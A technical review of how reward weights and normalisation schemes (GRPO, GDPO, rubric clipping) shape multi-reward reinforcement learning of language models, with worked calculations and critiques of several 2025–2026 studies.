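Equally weighted rewards have unequal influence when their spreads differ, because a reward affects training only when it differs between responses to the same prompt. If all 16 responses to a prompt have the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to every total, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean, so the coefficient on format makes no difference. A reward that varies widely can determine most of the rankings by itself, even when every coefficient is 1.

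### The effective weight

The effective weight measures this influence. It is the share of the variation in the combined reward that one component supplies:

e_i = w_i Cov(r_i, R) / Var(R)

Here w_i is the nominal weight of reward r_i, R is the weighted sum, and the covariance and variance run over the responses to one prompt. The effective weights add up to 1, because the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances among its parts. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, base their analysis of GRPO on this identity. GRPO's advantage splits into one part for each reward:

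A = Σ w_i (r_i − mean(r_i)) / std(R)

Multiplying both sides by A and averaging over the group gives 1 on the left and the sum of the effective weights on the right. So the effective weight e_i is the share of the average squared advantage that comes from reward i.

Take two independent rewards, each worth 0 or 1, with equal nominal weights. If a model scores 1 on a reward with probability p, that reward's variance is p(1 − p).

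| Stage of training | Variance of accuracy | Variance of format | Effective weight of accuracy | Effective weight of format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy earned 10% of the time, format 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 26% | 74% |
| Accuracy earned 10% of the time, format 99% | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 90% | 10% |

The format reward accounts for about 74% of the variance at first. Once the model has learned the format, the accuracy reward accounts for about 90%, even though the weights have not changed. To give both rewards the same effective weight, a developer would need nominal weights of 5:3 in favour of accuracy at first and 3:1 in favour of format once the model has learned it.

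Equal influence isn't obviously desirable. A reward that the model already earns 99% of the time needs little further influence, and the model may have to learn format first because a checker must find an answer before grading it. If only well-formatted answers can count as correct, the format and correctness rewards have a covariance of 0.05 at the first stage, which lowers format's effective weight from 74% to 68%.

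An effective weight can be negative. Suppose the brevity reward has 0.3 times the standard deviation of the correctness reward, and the two have a correlation of −0.6. With equal nominal weights, brevity has an effective weight of −12%. Responses with high totals then tend to be longer, so training can make the model wordier even though the total includes a reward for brevity.

The variation has to occur between responses to the same prompt. If a model always solves one prompt in ten and never solves the others, accuracy has a variance of 0.09 across the batch but zero variance within each prompt's group of responses, so it contributes nothing to the GRPO update. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified policy and a 0/1 reward with one correct answer per prompt: the gradient of the expected reward is at most proportional to the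 reward's variance. But variance alone doesn't show how easily a model can improve, because a judge's random errors also add variance. These errors raise a reward's effective weight without making it more informative.

### Scores without a common scale

Differences in numerical range can have a larger effect than differences in pass rate. In an example from Hu and colleagues with four responses and three rewards, the first two rewards have variances of about 0.17 each, the third has a variance of 14.17, and the sum of the three has a variance of 15.55. By the formula above, the third reward has an effective weight of 93% and the others about 3% each.

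A developer can see and change the ranges of rule checks, but reward models fitted to preferences have no natural common scale. The fitting formula σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The size of the differences depends on how predictable people's choices were. If labellers split 60 to 40 over which of two responses has the better tone, the best-fitting difference is about 0.4. If they agree 95% of the time about which one is more toxic, it is about 3. Summing the two models' scores then gives toxicity much more influence because labellers agreed about it, whether or not the developer considers it more important. If a reward model can rank every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores always improves the fit, so their spread also depends partly on when training stopped.

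*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats only the rank order of such scores as trustworthy, because a gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality among some responses and mean nothing among others. It describes an algorithm, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, that keeps only each response's rank in its group. Ranking the responses separately on each reward would give all the rewards the same spread if there were no ties. But a trivial difference would then count as much as a large one. Ranking would also discard information where the reward model is well calibrated, because a gap of 1 there does predict that the higher-scoring response will be preferred 73% of the time.

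### Sums, averages and the KL penalty

The sum of K rewards is K times their average. Since the optimal policy depends on the ratio of the weights to β, switching from a sum to an average has the same effect as keeping the sum and multiplying β by K.

Suppose there are five rewards, β is 0.1, and two responses that are equally likely under the reference model have total rewards that differ by 0.5. If the policy trains on the sum, the optimal policy is about 148 times as likely to give the better response as the other (e^(0.5/0.1)). If it trains on the average, the factor is about 2.7 (e^(0.1/0.1)). A developer who compares a sum with an average at the same β is therefore also changing the strength of the penalty relative to the reward.

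GRPO's normalisation cancels any factor common to all the weights, including K. The usual version keeps the KL penalty as a separate term outside the normalisation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies division by the group's standard deviation as the step that sets GRPO apart. The variant Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so the factor remains. When training has no KL penalty, which Ge and colleagues describe as a successful choice in recent work with rule-checked rewards, the factor changes only the size of the updates.

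### Normalising before or after the sum

Ge and colleagues show that, even with a single reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the reward varies little and the objective curves less. In their simplified setting, GRPO has a better convergence bound than the same method without the division when the average standard deviation within prompts is below 0.4. On mathematics problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

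With several rewards, GRPO normalises only the total, so the reward with the most variation keeps its advantage. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, gives this as the problem that GDPO addresses. GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A_k = (r_k − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

A = w_1 A_1 + … + w_K A_K

A last step subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch of prompts and divides by the standard deviation over the batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some runs failed to converge. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shows that the step also changes training on a single reward. If rewards vary within only M of the B groups in a batch, the step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), which doubles them when a quarter of the groups vary.

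With two rewards, GDPO turns equal nominal weights into equal effective weights whenever both rewards vary and don't cancel exactly. With three or more, correlated rewards can together still outweigh the others. In the example from Hu and colleagues, the first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, but each has a correlation of only 0.11 with the third. Normalising each reward separately cuts the third reward's effective weight from 93% to 23% and gives the first two 39% each. If the first two measure nearly the same quality, that quality counts almost twice.

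Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with the smallest possible case, in which the policy samples two responses and each of two checks gives each response a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows the advantages before the batch step.

| First response passes | Second response passes | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check | One check | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
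| Neither check | Both checks | (0, 2) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) |

GRPO divides a gap of 2 by a standard deviation twice as large as the one for a gap of 1, so both gaps give the same result. In GDPO, each check on which the responses differ contributes 0.71, and a check on which they agree contributes nothing. Liu and colleagues argue that a response that passes both checks should produce a stronger signal than one that passes only one.

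In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, GDPO with equal weights gives advantages of zero, not the non-zero values they expect. Three responses have scores of (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are also zero. GDPO normalises the scores to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel when added with equal weights.

GDPO gives different advantages to some responses with the same total score. Suppose four responses score (1, 0, 0, 0) on one check and (0, 1, 1, 0) on another. Under GRPO, the first three responses all have an advantage of 0.5. Under GDPO, the first has 0.63 and the next two have 0.37, because a response gets more credit for passing a check that fewer responses in the group pass.

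*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) proves a general version of this contrast for rewards that can take any value. When the rewards of all but one response in a group of at least three are fixed, the group's mean and standard deviation depend on the remaining response only through its weighted sum of rewards, s. Its GRPO advantage is therefore a function f(s), and all reward vectors with the same weighted sum have the same advantage. Under separate normalisation, the advantage is Σ w_k f_k(r_k), with a different function for each reward, so two vectors with the same weighted sum generally have different advantages.

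The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that GRPO makes an error. If the weights express what the developer wants, two responses with the same weighted sum are equally good and should have the same advantage. GDPO also reduces several rewards to one number, so it gives many different reward vectors the same advantage as well. Its trade-offs between rewards depend on how much each reward varies in the group, and developers may or may not prefer them to the trade-offs set by their weights. Liu and colleagues also count more distinct advantage values for GDPO than for GRPO. Adding random noise would raise that count too, so a higher count doesn't show that GDPO is better, and the case for it depends on experiments.

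### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

The tool-calling task in *GDPO* combines a format reward of 0 or 1 with a correctness reward from −3 to 3, which depends on whether the model chose the right tools, parameter names and values. If half the responses had the right format, correctness had a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two rewards were independent, format would supply only 10% of the variance of their sum. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. The table shows their results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, averaged over five training runs.

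| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, by 0.6 to 4.3 percentage points. The model trained without the division never learned the format, probably because GRPO scales a format difference up to full size in groups where every response is equally correct, whereas without the division the difference stays small in every group.

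In the mathematics experiments both rewards are 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per prompt. With both GDPO and GRPO, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On AIME, a hard competition, this model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The share of its responses that were too long was 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. The larger DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO. On easier tests the differences were smaller, and GRPO was slightly ahead in several cases.

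Neither method improved AIME accuracy over the starting models, which scored 29.8% and 55.4%. But more than 85% of the starting models' responses had exceeded the length limit, so both methods greatly reduced the amount of text.

Normalisation helps explain why GDPO controls length more tightly than GRPO. Once nearly every response is short enough, a typical group has at most one length violation. In a group of 16 responses, GDPO normalises the length reward separately and gives that violation a score of −3.75. If half the answers in the group are correct, GRPO's length component is only between −1.5 and −1.8, so GDPO penalises the violation at least twice as heavily.

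Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on all four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates of the two methods were within a point of each other, but GDPO still produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses on every benchmark.

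Other groups' comparisons have given mixed results. Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model to caption images with three equally weighted rewards: the precision of its claims, coverage of a reference caption, and language quality. Training with each reward normalised separately raised the model's DCScore, a measure of correctness and completeness, from 43.3 before training to 52.0. Training with the rewards normalised after they were summed lowered it to 38.0 and shortened the captions from 131 words or tokens to 96.

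Hu and colleagues found that GDPO had little benefit over GRPO on code. They combined seven rewards with unequal weights and compared average pass rates on four benchmarks. GDPO's difference from GRPO was −0.01, −0.19, +0.12 and +1.60 points for models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their own method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It keeps GRPO's numerator and divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations between rewards, so it changes how far each group moves the model but not the effective weights within the group. Some of the gain from changing the normalisation may therefore come from better step sizes instead of a better balance between rewards.

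### The length weight and the conditioned reward

If one reward is easier than another, the obvious remedy is to lower its weight. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B by keeping the correctness weight at 1 and reducing the length weight. They then repeated the sweep with a conditioned length reward, which a response earned only if its answer was also correct. The table shows AIME accuracy and, in brackets, the share of responses over the length limit.

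| Weight on length | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

With the plain reward, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on length, and only 0.25 produced a clear increase. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, which the weights have to be unequal enough to overcome. Accuracy under GRPO rose at each step, by 3.1 points in all, so the weight had some influence even where length barely changed.

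Leaving normalisation aside, a simple calculation predicts much of this pattern. Let p_s be the chance that a short response is correct and p_l the chance that a long one is. With the plain reward and a length weight of w, the average reward is p_s + w for a short response and p_l for a long one. The long response therefore does better only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. This is impossible when w is 1. When w is 0.5, the increase must be more than 50 percentage points, which is possible on few problems.

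With the conditioned reward, a short response has an expected reward of (1 + w)p_s and a long one has p_l, where p_s and p_l are their probabilities of being correct. The long response is therefore favoured when p_l > (1 + w)p_s. On a hard problem that short responses solve 5% of the time and long ones 20%, the plain reward favours the short response even at w = 0.25, by 0.30 to 0.20. The conditioned reward favours the long response even at w = 1, by 0.20 to 0.10. Conditioning lets the model use tokens where they help most and removes the incentive to give short wrong answers.

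The results fit this account. At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%. With conditioning, 12.3% of responses were overlong, compared with the original 85.6%. Across five mathematics tests, GDPO's average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. GRPO's average stayed at 68.3% at that weight but reached 70.6% at a weight of 0.25.

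Changing the weight on the conditioned reward also had a more predictable effect. Under GRPO, each reduction in the weight produced more long responses, although under GDPO most of the change came with the first reduction. AIME has only 30 problems, and Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs only for tool calling, so differences of a point or two in this table may be due to chance.

### Noise in a nearly constant reward

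Separate normalisation can also make a meaningless difference count as much as a real one. *CONCUR* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct responses, seven of which have the same score on a secondary reward while the eighth scores lower by δ. The eighth response has a normalised score of −2.47 whether δ is 1 or 0.001, because its deviation from the mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to δ, which cancels. In general, if one response in a group of G differs from the others and the others all have the same score, its normalised score has a magnitude of (G − 1)/√G.

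In a second group from the same paper, four responses are correct and get full marks on the secondary reward, while four are wrong and get zero on both rewards. Each wrong response scores −0.94 on each reward, or −1.87 in total. So before any batch step, a correct response with a trivial flaw receives a larger penalty than a wrong one.

GRPO has the same weakness in the first group. When every response is correct, only the secondary reward varies in the total, and GRPO also scales its trivial difference up to −2.47. When correctness varies too, GRPO divides by a standard deviation that comes mostly from correctness, so the trivial difference stays small, whereas GDPO still scales it up to full size.

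*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this problem in agents trained with GRPO and a small extra reward at each step for predicting their next observation. Normalisation cancelled the coefficient on this reward and scaled a tiny signal up to advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. The implementation pooled up to 200 steps in each group, which allows normalised scores of up to about 14, compared with a maximum of 1.5 in a group of four.

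*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so prompts whose rewards vary little produce the noisiest updates. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, reports that GRPO's division by the standard deviation is nearly harmless for 0/1 rewards. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of such a reward is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51.

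The danger arises when scores are fractional. If 40 people each name items they would choose, and one list in a group includes an item that only one person named, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its output, so they call this a worst case.

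The small constant ε that GDPO implementations add to the standard deviation suppresses only differences smaller than ε. Defenders of GDPO point to this constant, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on it to steady a reward that barely varies within a group. With ε = 0.0001, a rounding error that produces a δ of 0.000001 in the group of eight gives a harmless score of −0.009. But a δ of 0.01, which an unreliable judge model could easily produce by chance, still gives −2.41.

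Another option is to estimate each reward's spread once, over many prompts. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets each weight to 1/σ, where σ is the reward's standard deviation in a sample of about 5% of the training data. It then doubles the weight on covering the right topics relative to the weight on length, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This removes differences in units without enlarging a tiny difference in a single group. But weights from one early sample don't follow later changes in spread. In the earlier example, accuracy and format would start with equal influence, but format's effective weight would fall to about 4% once the model earned the format reward 99% of the time.

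### Rubric criteria with unequal gains

The methods above do not distinguish variation that reflects real quality from variation that reflects a judge's quirks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The judge answers Yes or No to each criterion, and the score is the log-probability of Yes minus the log-probability of No. The reward gain Δ_k of criterion k is the average score of responses that truly satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. If the criterion has weight w_k, satisfying it therefore adds w_k Δ_k to the expected reward, not w_k. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains on one dataset averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so equally weighted criteria contributed very unequal amounts.

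To trace the effect on rankings, Fan and colleagues split the reward difference between two responses into three parts. The first is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain, and it always favours the response that satisfies more criteria. The second comes from the unequal gains and can favour either response. The third is what remains of the judge's scores after subtracting their averages for satisfied and unsatisfied responses.

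Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 5 and 5. One response satisfies the second and third criteria, and another satisfies only the first. The first part favours the better response by 10/3, but the second part favours the worse one by 20/3, so without any residual error the worse response scores 10/3 higher. Real scores showed the same tendency. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the reward ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the second part favoured the better response and 86% when it favoured the worse one.

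Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the natural remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. They rescaled using the true labels, which developers wouldn't normally have. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the equally weighted reward ranked all the responses correctly.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised | Scores clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
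| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 12.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 22.0% | 42.1% |

A criterion often has a small gain because the judge can barely tell whether a response satisfies it. Dividing by the gain then enlarges the judge's errors along with the signal. The same reasoning applies to GDPO when a reward varies little and most of its variation is noise.

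Fan and colleagues' remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits how much any criterion can contribute. For each prompt, it pools the scores of all responses on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. It then raises every score below the lower median to that median and lowers every score above the upper median to the upper median. In the example with three criteria, if clipping reduced the gap of 20 to 8 and left the gaps of 5 alone, the better response would win by 2/3.

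As the table shows, clipping improved on raw scores in all four settings, though by less than two points in three of them. Most of the improvement comes from the upper limit. Clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of the 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 when both limits were used. The RubricHub-6 labels come from a model's review instead of human annotation.

The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks that had 31 or 32 criteria each, using three random seeds. On WritingBench, where a critic model grades the responses, the starting model scored 43.3. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, training on the judge's probabilities to 48.5, and training on clipped scores to 52.2. The standard deviations across seeds were below 0.5. All three methods weighted the criteria equally, so the differences came from how they transformed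 the scores.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether a developer can set priorities just by weighting each criterion according to its intended importance. On another part of PointRubric, the correct ranking counts each hard criterion three times as much as a soft one. They tried 3:1 weights with each combination of two judges and five ways of transforming the scores. The 3:1 weights ranked fewer groups correctly than equal weights in four of the ten cases, more in four, and the same number in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled rankings did better than equal weights in nine of the ten, because they could compensate for the judge's unequal gains as well as reflect the importance of each criterion.

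## Direct comparisons of equal and unequal weights

The most direct test of reward weights is to train the same model several times with only the weights changed and compare the results. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, did this with models that draw business process diagrams. They concluded that equal weights consistently work better than extra weight on one objective. But they also trained pairs of models on identical rewards, and the differences within those pairs make the conclusion much less certain.

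### Business process diagrams

The models read a description of a business process and write a diagram of it in BPMN, a standard notation. An automated evaluator gives each valid diagram three scores from 0 to 1:

- Syntactic quality averages 16 checks of the notation's rules, such as whether every split in the flow has a matching join.
- Pragmatic quality averages 15 measures of how easy the diagram is to understand, and it favours small, simple diagrams.
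- Semantic quality averages seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

Rombach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,552 examples, with four responses per prompt. Their algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, normalises the total reward within each group, as GRPO does. The weights were either equal or 3:1:1 in favour of one score, and in most runs an invalid diagram earned −1. Some models first had supervised fine-tuning on process diagrams. They count 48 configurations, but half only add a grammar that restricts the output at test time, so there are 24 trained models. Each model was trained once, and each configuration generated one diagram for each of 105 test descriptions.

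The models in the table first had supervised fine-tuning and were then trained with the penalty for invalid diagrams. The quality scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Model and weights | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid, of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, syntactic × 3 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
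| Llama, pragmatic × 3 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama, semantic × 3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Qwen, equal | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, syntactic × 3 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen, pragmatic × 3 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen, semantic × 3 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

For Llama, equal weights scored best on every measure. Tripling the weight on syntax gave the worst syntactic quality, 0.662 compared with 0.926 for equal weights. Tripling the weight on semantic quality produced only 38 valid diagrams.

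The Qwen results are mixed. Extra weight on pragmatic quality raised it from 0.923 to 0.946 and also raised semantic quality, but syntactic quality fell from 0.888 to 0.812. A developer who cares most about readable diagrams might want that tradeoff. When semantic quality was given extra weight, its score fell from 0.567 to 0.548.

A trade-off between objectives can't explain the Llama results. With 60% of the weight on syntax, valid diagrams from the syntax-weighted model average 0.6 × 0.662 + 0.2 × 0.884 + 0.2 × 0.551 = 0.68. The equal-weight model's diagrams would average 0.86 under the same weights, so training missed a much better policy for the 3:1:1 reward. The other two unequally weighted Llama models and the Qwen model with extra semantic weight also scored lower on their own rewards than the equal-weight model would have.

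Rombach and colleagues suggest that a dominant weight makes the ranking within each group depend on one score. If the four responses hardly differ on that score, the advantages are mostly noise. This could happen, but 3:1:1 is a modest change from equal weights. When the scores are uncorrelated and have equal spread, the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.87 with the equal average.

The penalty for invalid diagrams also limits the effect of the weights. Suppose three valid diagrams receive rewards of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 and an invalid one receives −1. The advantages are then 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and −1.50, so validity determines almost the whole update. Only 36 of Llama's 105 diagrams were valid before reinforcement learning, so many groups early in training probably contained a similar mix of valid and invalid diagrams.

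### Two runs with the same reward

Two of the six reward functions are mathematically identical. Both give each score a weight of one third and penalise invalid diagrams by −1, but their code was written separately. Rombach and colleagues included both to check whether the implementation affected the results. The table shows both results, with the run from the previous table second.

| Model and starting point | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Valid, of 105 |
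|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned first | 0.869 and 0.926 | 0.923 and 0.934 | 101 and 102 |
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 0.839 and 0.664 | 0.937 and 0.885 | 39 and 88 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned first | 0.876 and 0.888 | 0.922 and 0.923 | 101 and 101 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 0.895 and 0.875 | 0.904 and 0.920 | 87 and 94 |

Chance or a difference in the code may have caused the gaps between the two equal-weight runs, but the weights can't have. The gaps are large for Llama. In the fine-tuned setting, the pragmatic-weighted model's syntactic score of 0.871 is well below one equal-weight run's 0.926 but slightly above the other's 0.869.

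A similar collapse also occurred under equal weights. The syntax-weighted Llama model scored 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551 on the three qualities. One of the equal-weight models without fine-tuning scored 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546, which suggests that both models learned to produce much the same kind of poor diagram. The other equal-weight model without fine-tuning did not collapse in this way, but it produced few valid diagrams.

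Scoring only valid diagrams can change which run scores higher. Of the two equal-weight Llama runs without fine-tuning, the one with 39 valid diagrams has the higher syntactic score, 0.839 against 0.664. If every invalid diagram counted as zero, its score would be 0.31 and the other run's would be 0.56. For the fine-tuned Llama models, counting invalid diagrams as zero would increase the lead that equal weights already have.

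The paper's significance tests compare two trained models on the same test descriptions to check whether the average difference could be zero. A small p-value therefore shows that these two models differ, but not that training again with the same weights would reproduce the difference. For example, the syntactic scores of the fine-tuned Llama models trained on identical rewards differ with an adjusted p-value below 0.00002. Rombach and colleagues mention chance variation in training as a possible reason for that gap, but they don't allow for it in their conclusion about weights.

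How often extra weight on a score raises that score also depends on which equal-weight run is the baseline. Across both models and both starting points, 12 runs gave extra weight to one score. In six of them, the emphasised score was higher than in the equal-weight run that the paper uses as its reference. It was higher in five when compared with the equal-weight run with the identical reward. Of the six runs without fine-tuning, five beat the reference run on the emphasised score.

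Some of the effect on Llama may still be real. A third equal-weight reward drops the penalty for invalid diagrams, and dropping it made no significant difference to the fine-tuned Llama model. All three equal-weight runs that started from the fine-tuned model had higher pragmatic quality and more valid diagrams than all three unequal-weight runs. If the weights made no difference, the equal-weight runs would still take the top three places on a given measure one time in 20. This is weak evidence, particularly for measures picked after seeing the results, and the pattern disappears without fine-tuning. Variation between runs could therefore explain all of the smaller Llama differences, and possibly the collapse too.

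Equal weights did not prevent collapse in Qwen either. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned Qwen model trained on equal weights reached a pragmatic quality of 0.964 but a syntactic quality of only 0.750. The standard deviation of its syntactic scores was 0.002, because the model drew nearly the same simple structure for every description.

### How much repeated runs differ

Repeated runs in other projects usually end closer together than the Llama pairs. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three GRPO runs, differing only in random seed, of a model that locates items on a computer screen. Accuracy varied by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs on mathematics had average scores between 49.5% and 50.2%, but their scores on the 2024 AIME competition ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical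 runs of an agent that works on programming tasks. Their averages differed by up to 1.6 points on familiar tasks and 2.0 points on unfamiliar ones.

Small differences between seeds can change which method seems better. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant on AIME problems, using three seeds. When the model had one attempt per problem, the variant scored 8.3%, 8.6% and 8.2%, and GRPO scored 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7%. The variant scored higher only on the second seed, so a comparison using a single seed could have favored either method. With 256 attempts per problem, the variant led on every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

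The usual error bar covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions, so it leaves out variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating supervised fine-tuning with different seeds produced variation about twice as large as that error bar.

These figures don't necessarily apply to the process diagrams. Runs of a stable recipe cluster around one result, but if a recipe sometimes collapses, its runs fall into two groups far apart. A handful of runs is too few to show how often it collapses.

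### Peer reviews with uniform and fitted weights

The unequal weights in the diagram study were round numbers chosen for the experiment. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) compared equal weights with weights fitted to human preferences. They trained a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Eight of the nine rewards each measure how much of a review consists of one kind of sentence, such as criticism, praise or suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the manuscript's and is meant to capture relevance.

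Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted the weights to votes on which of two reviews was better, or whether they were equal. An ordinary preference model gave negative weights to several qualities, including criticism and concrete examples. They considered that implausible, so they required the weights to be positive and modelled ties separately. They chose the fitting method that best predicted held-out votes among 130 samples. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.57. They then rescaled the weights to add up to nine and gave every reward a weight of at least 0.01.

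METEOR received a weight of 8.67, suggestions 0.16, importance and relevance 0.11, and each of the other six rewards 0.01. Part of this imbalance comes from the different scales of the scores, since human reviews averaged only 0.026 on METEOR but 0.558 on materials and methods. The fitted weights also varied greatly with the method, and another method gave METEOR 3.70 and criticism 1.41, with an F1 score of 0.44.

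Both models had the same supervised fine-tuning and were then trained with GRPO on about 1,700 examples. The table compares them on 5,500 papers from the same collection as the training data.

| Reviews | Criticism | Praise | Suggestions | METEOR | Uniform total | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.212 | 0.129 | 0.175 | 0.026 | 1.654 | 0.285 |
| Trained with uniform weights | 0.310 | 0.605 | 0.548 | 0.034 | 3.884 | 0.470 |
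| Trained with fitted weights | 0.169 | 0.333 | 0.378 | 0.063 | 2.614 | 0.670 |

Each model scored highest on the total it was trained to maximise, and the same happened on papers from two other conferences, so these totals don't show which weights are better. But the weights did affect training. The model trained with the fitted weights had nearly twice the METEOR score of the uniform model and scored lower on all eight other qualities.

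Taechoyotin and Acuna read samples from both models and preferred the uniform one. They found the other model's reviews long, redundant and hard to follow, and attributed this to the weight given to METEOR. Their explanation is plausible, because METEOR measures overlap, and repeating more of a manuscript can increase a review's overlap with it. But they did not run a blinded evaluation with human experts, and they had selected training examples with high uniform reward, which may have favoured the uniform model.

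The paper criticizes existing AI reviewers for praising too much, and the developers wanted to reduce this. Equal weights avoided a badly estimated set of weights, but they rewarded praise as highly as criticism. The uniform model's praise score was almost five times that of human reviewers, while its criticism score was about one and a half times theirs.

### Weightings that differ by about a point

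*SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects in a model that reasons about images. A judge model gives each response's reasoning a 0 or 1 for sound logic, for freedom from hallucination and for consistency with the final answer. The thinking reward is the weighted average of these three scores. The researchers compared equal weights with three schemes that each put half the weight on one score and a quarter on each of the other two.

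| Weights | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 49.6 | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| Half on logic | 50.0 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Half on hallucination | 49.2 | 64.2 | 65.9 |
| Half on consistency | 49.3 | 63.5 | 66.5 |

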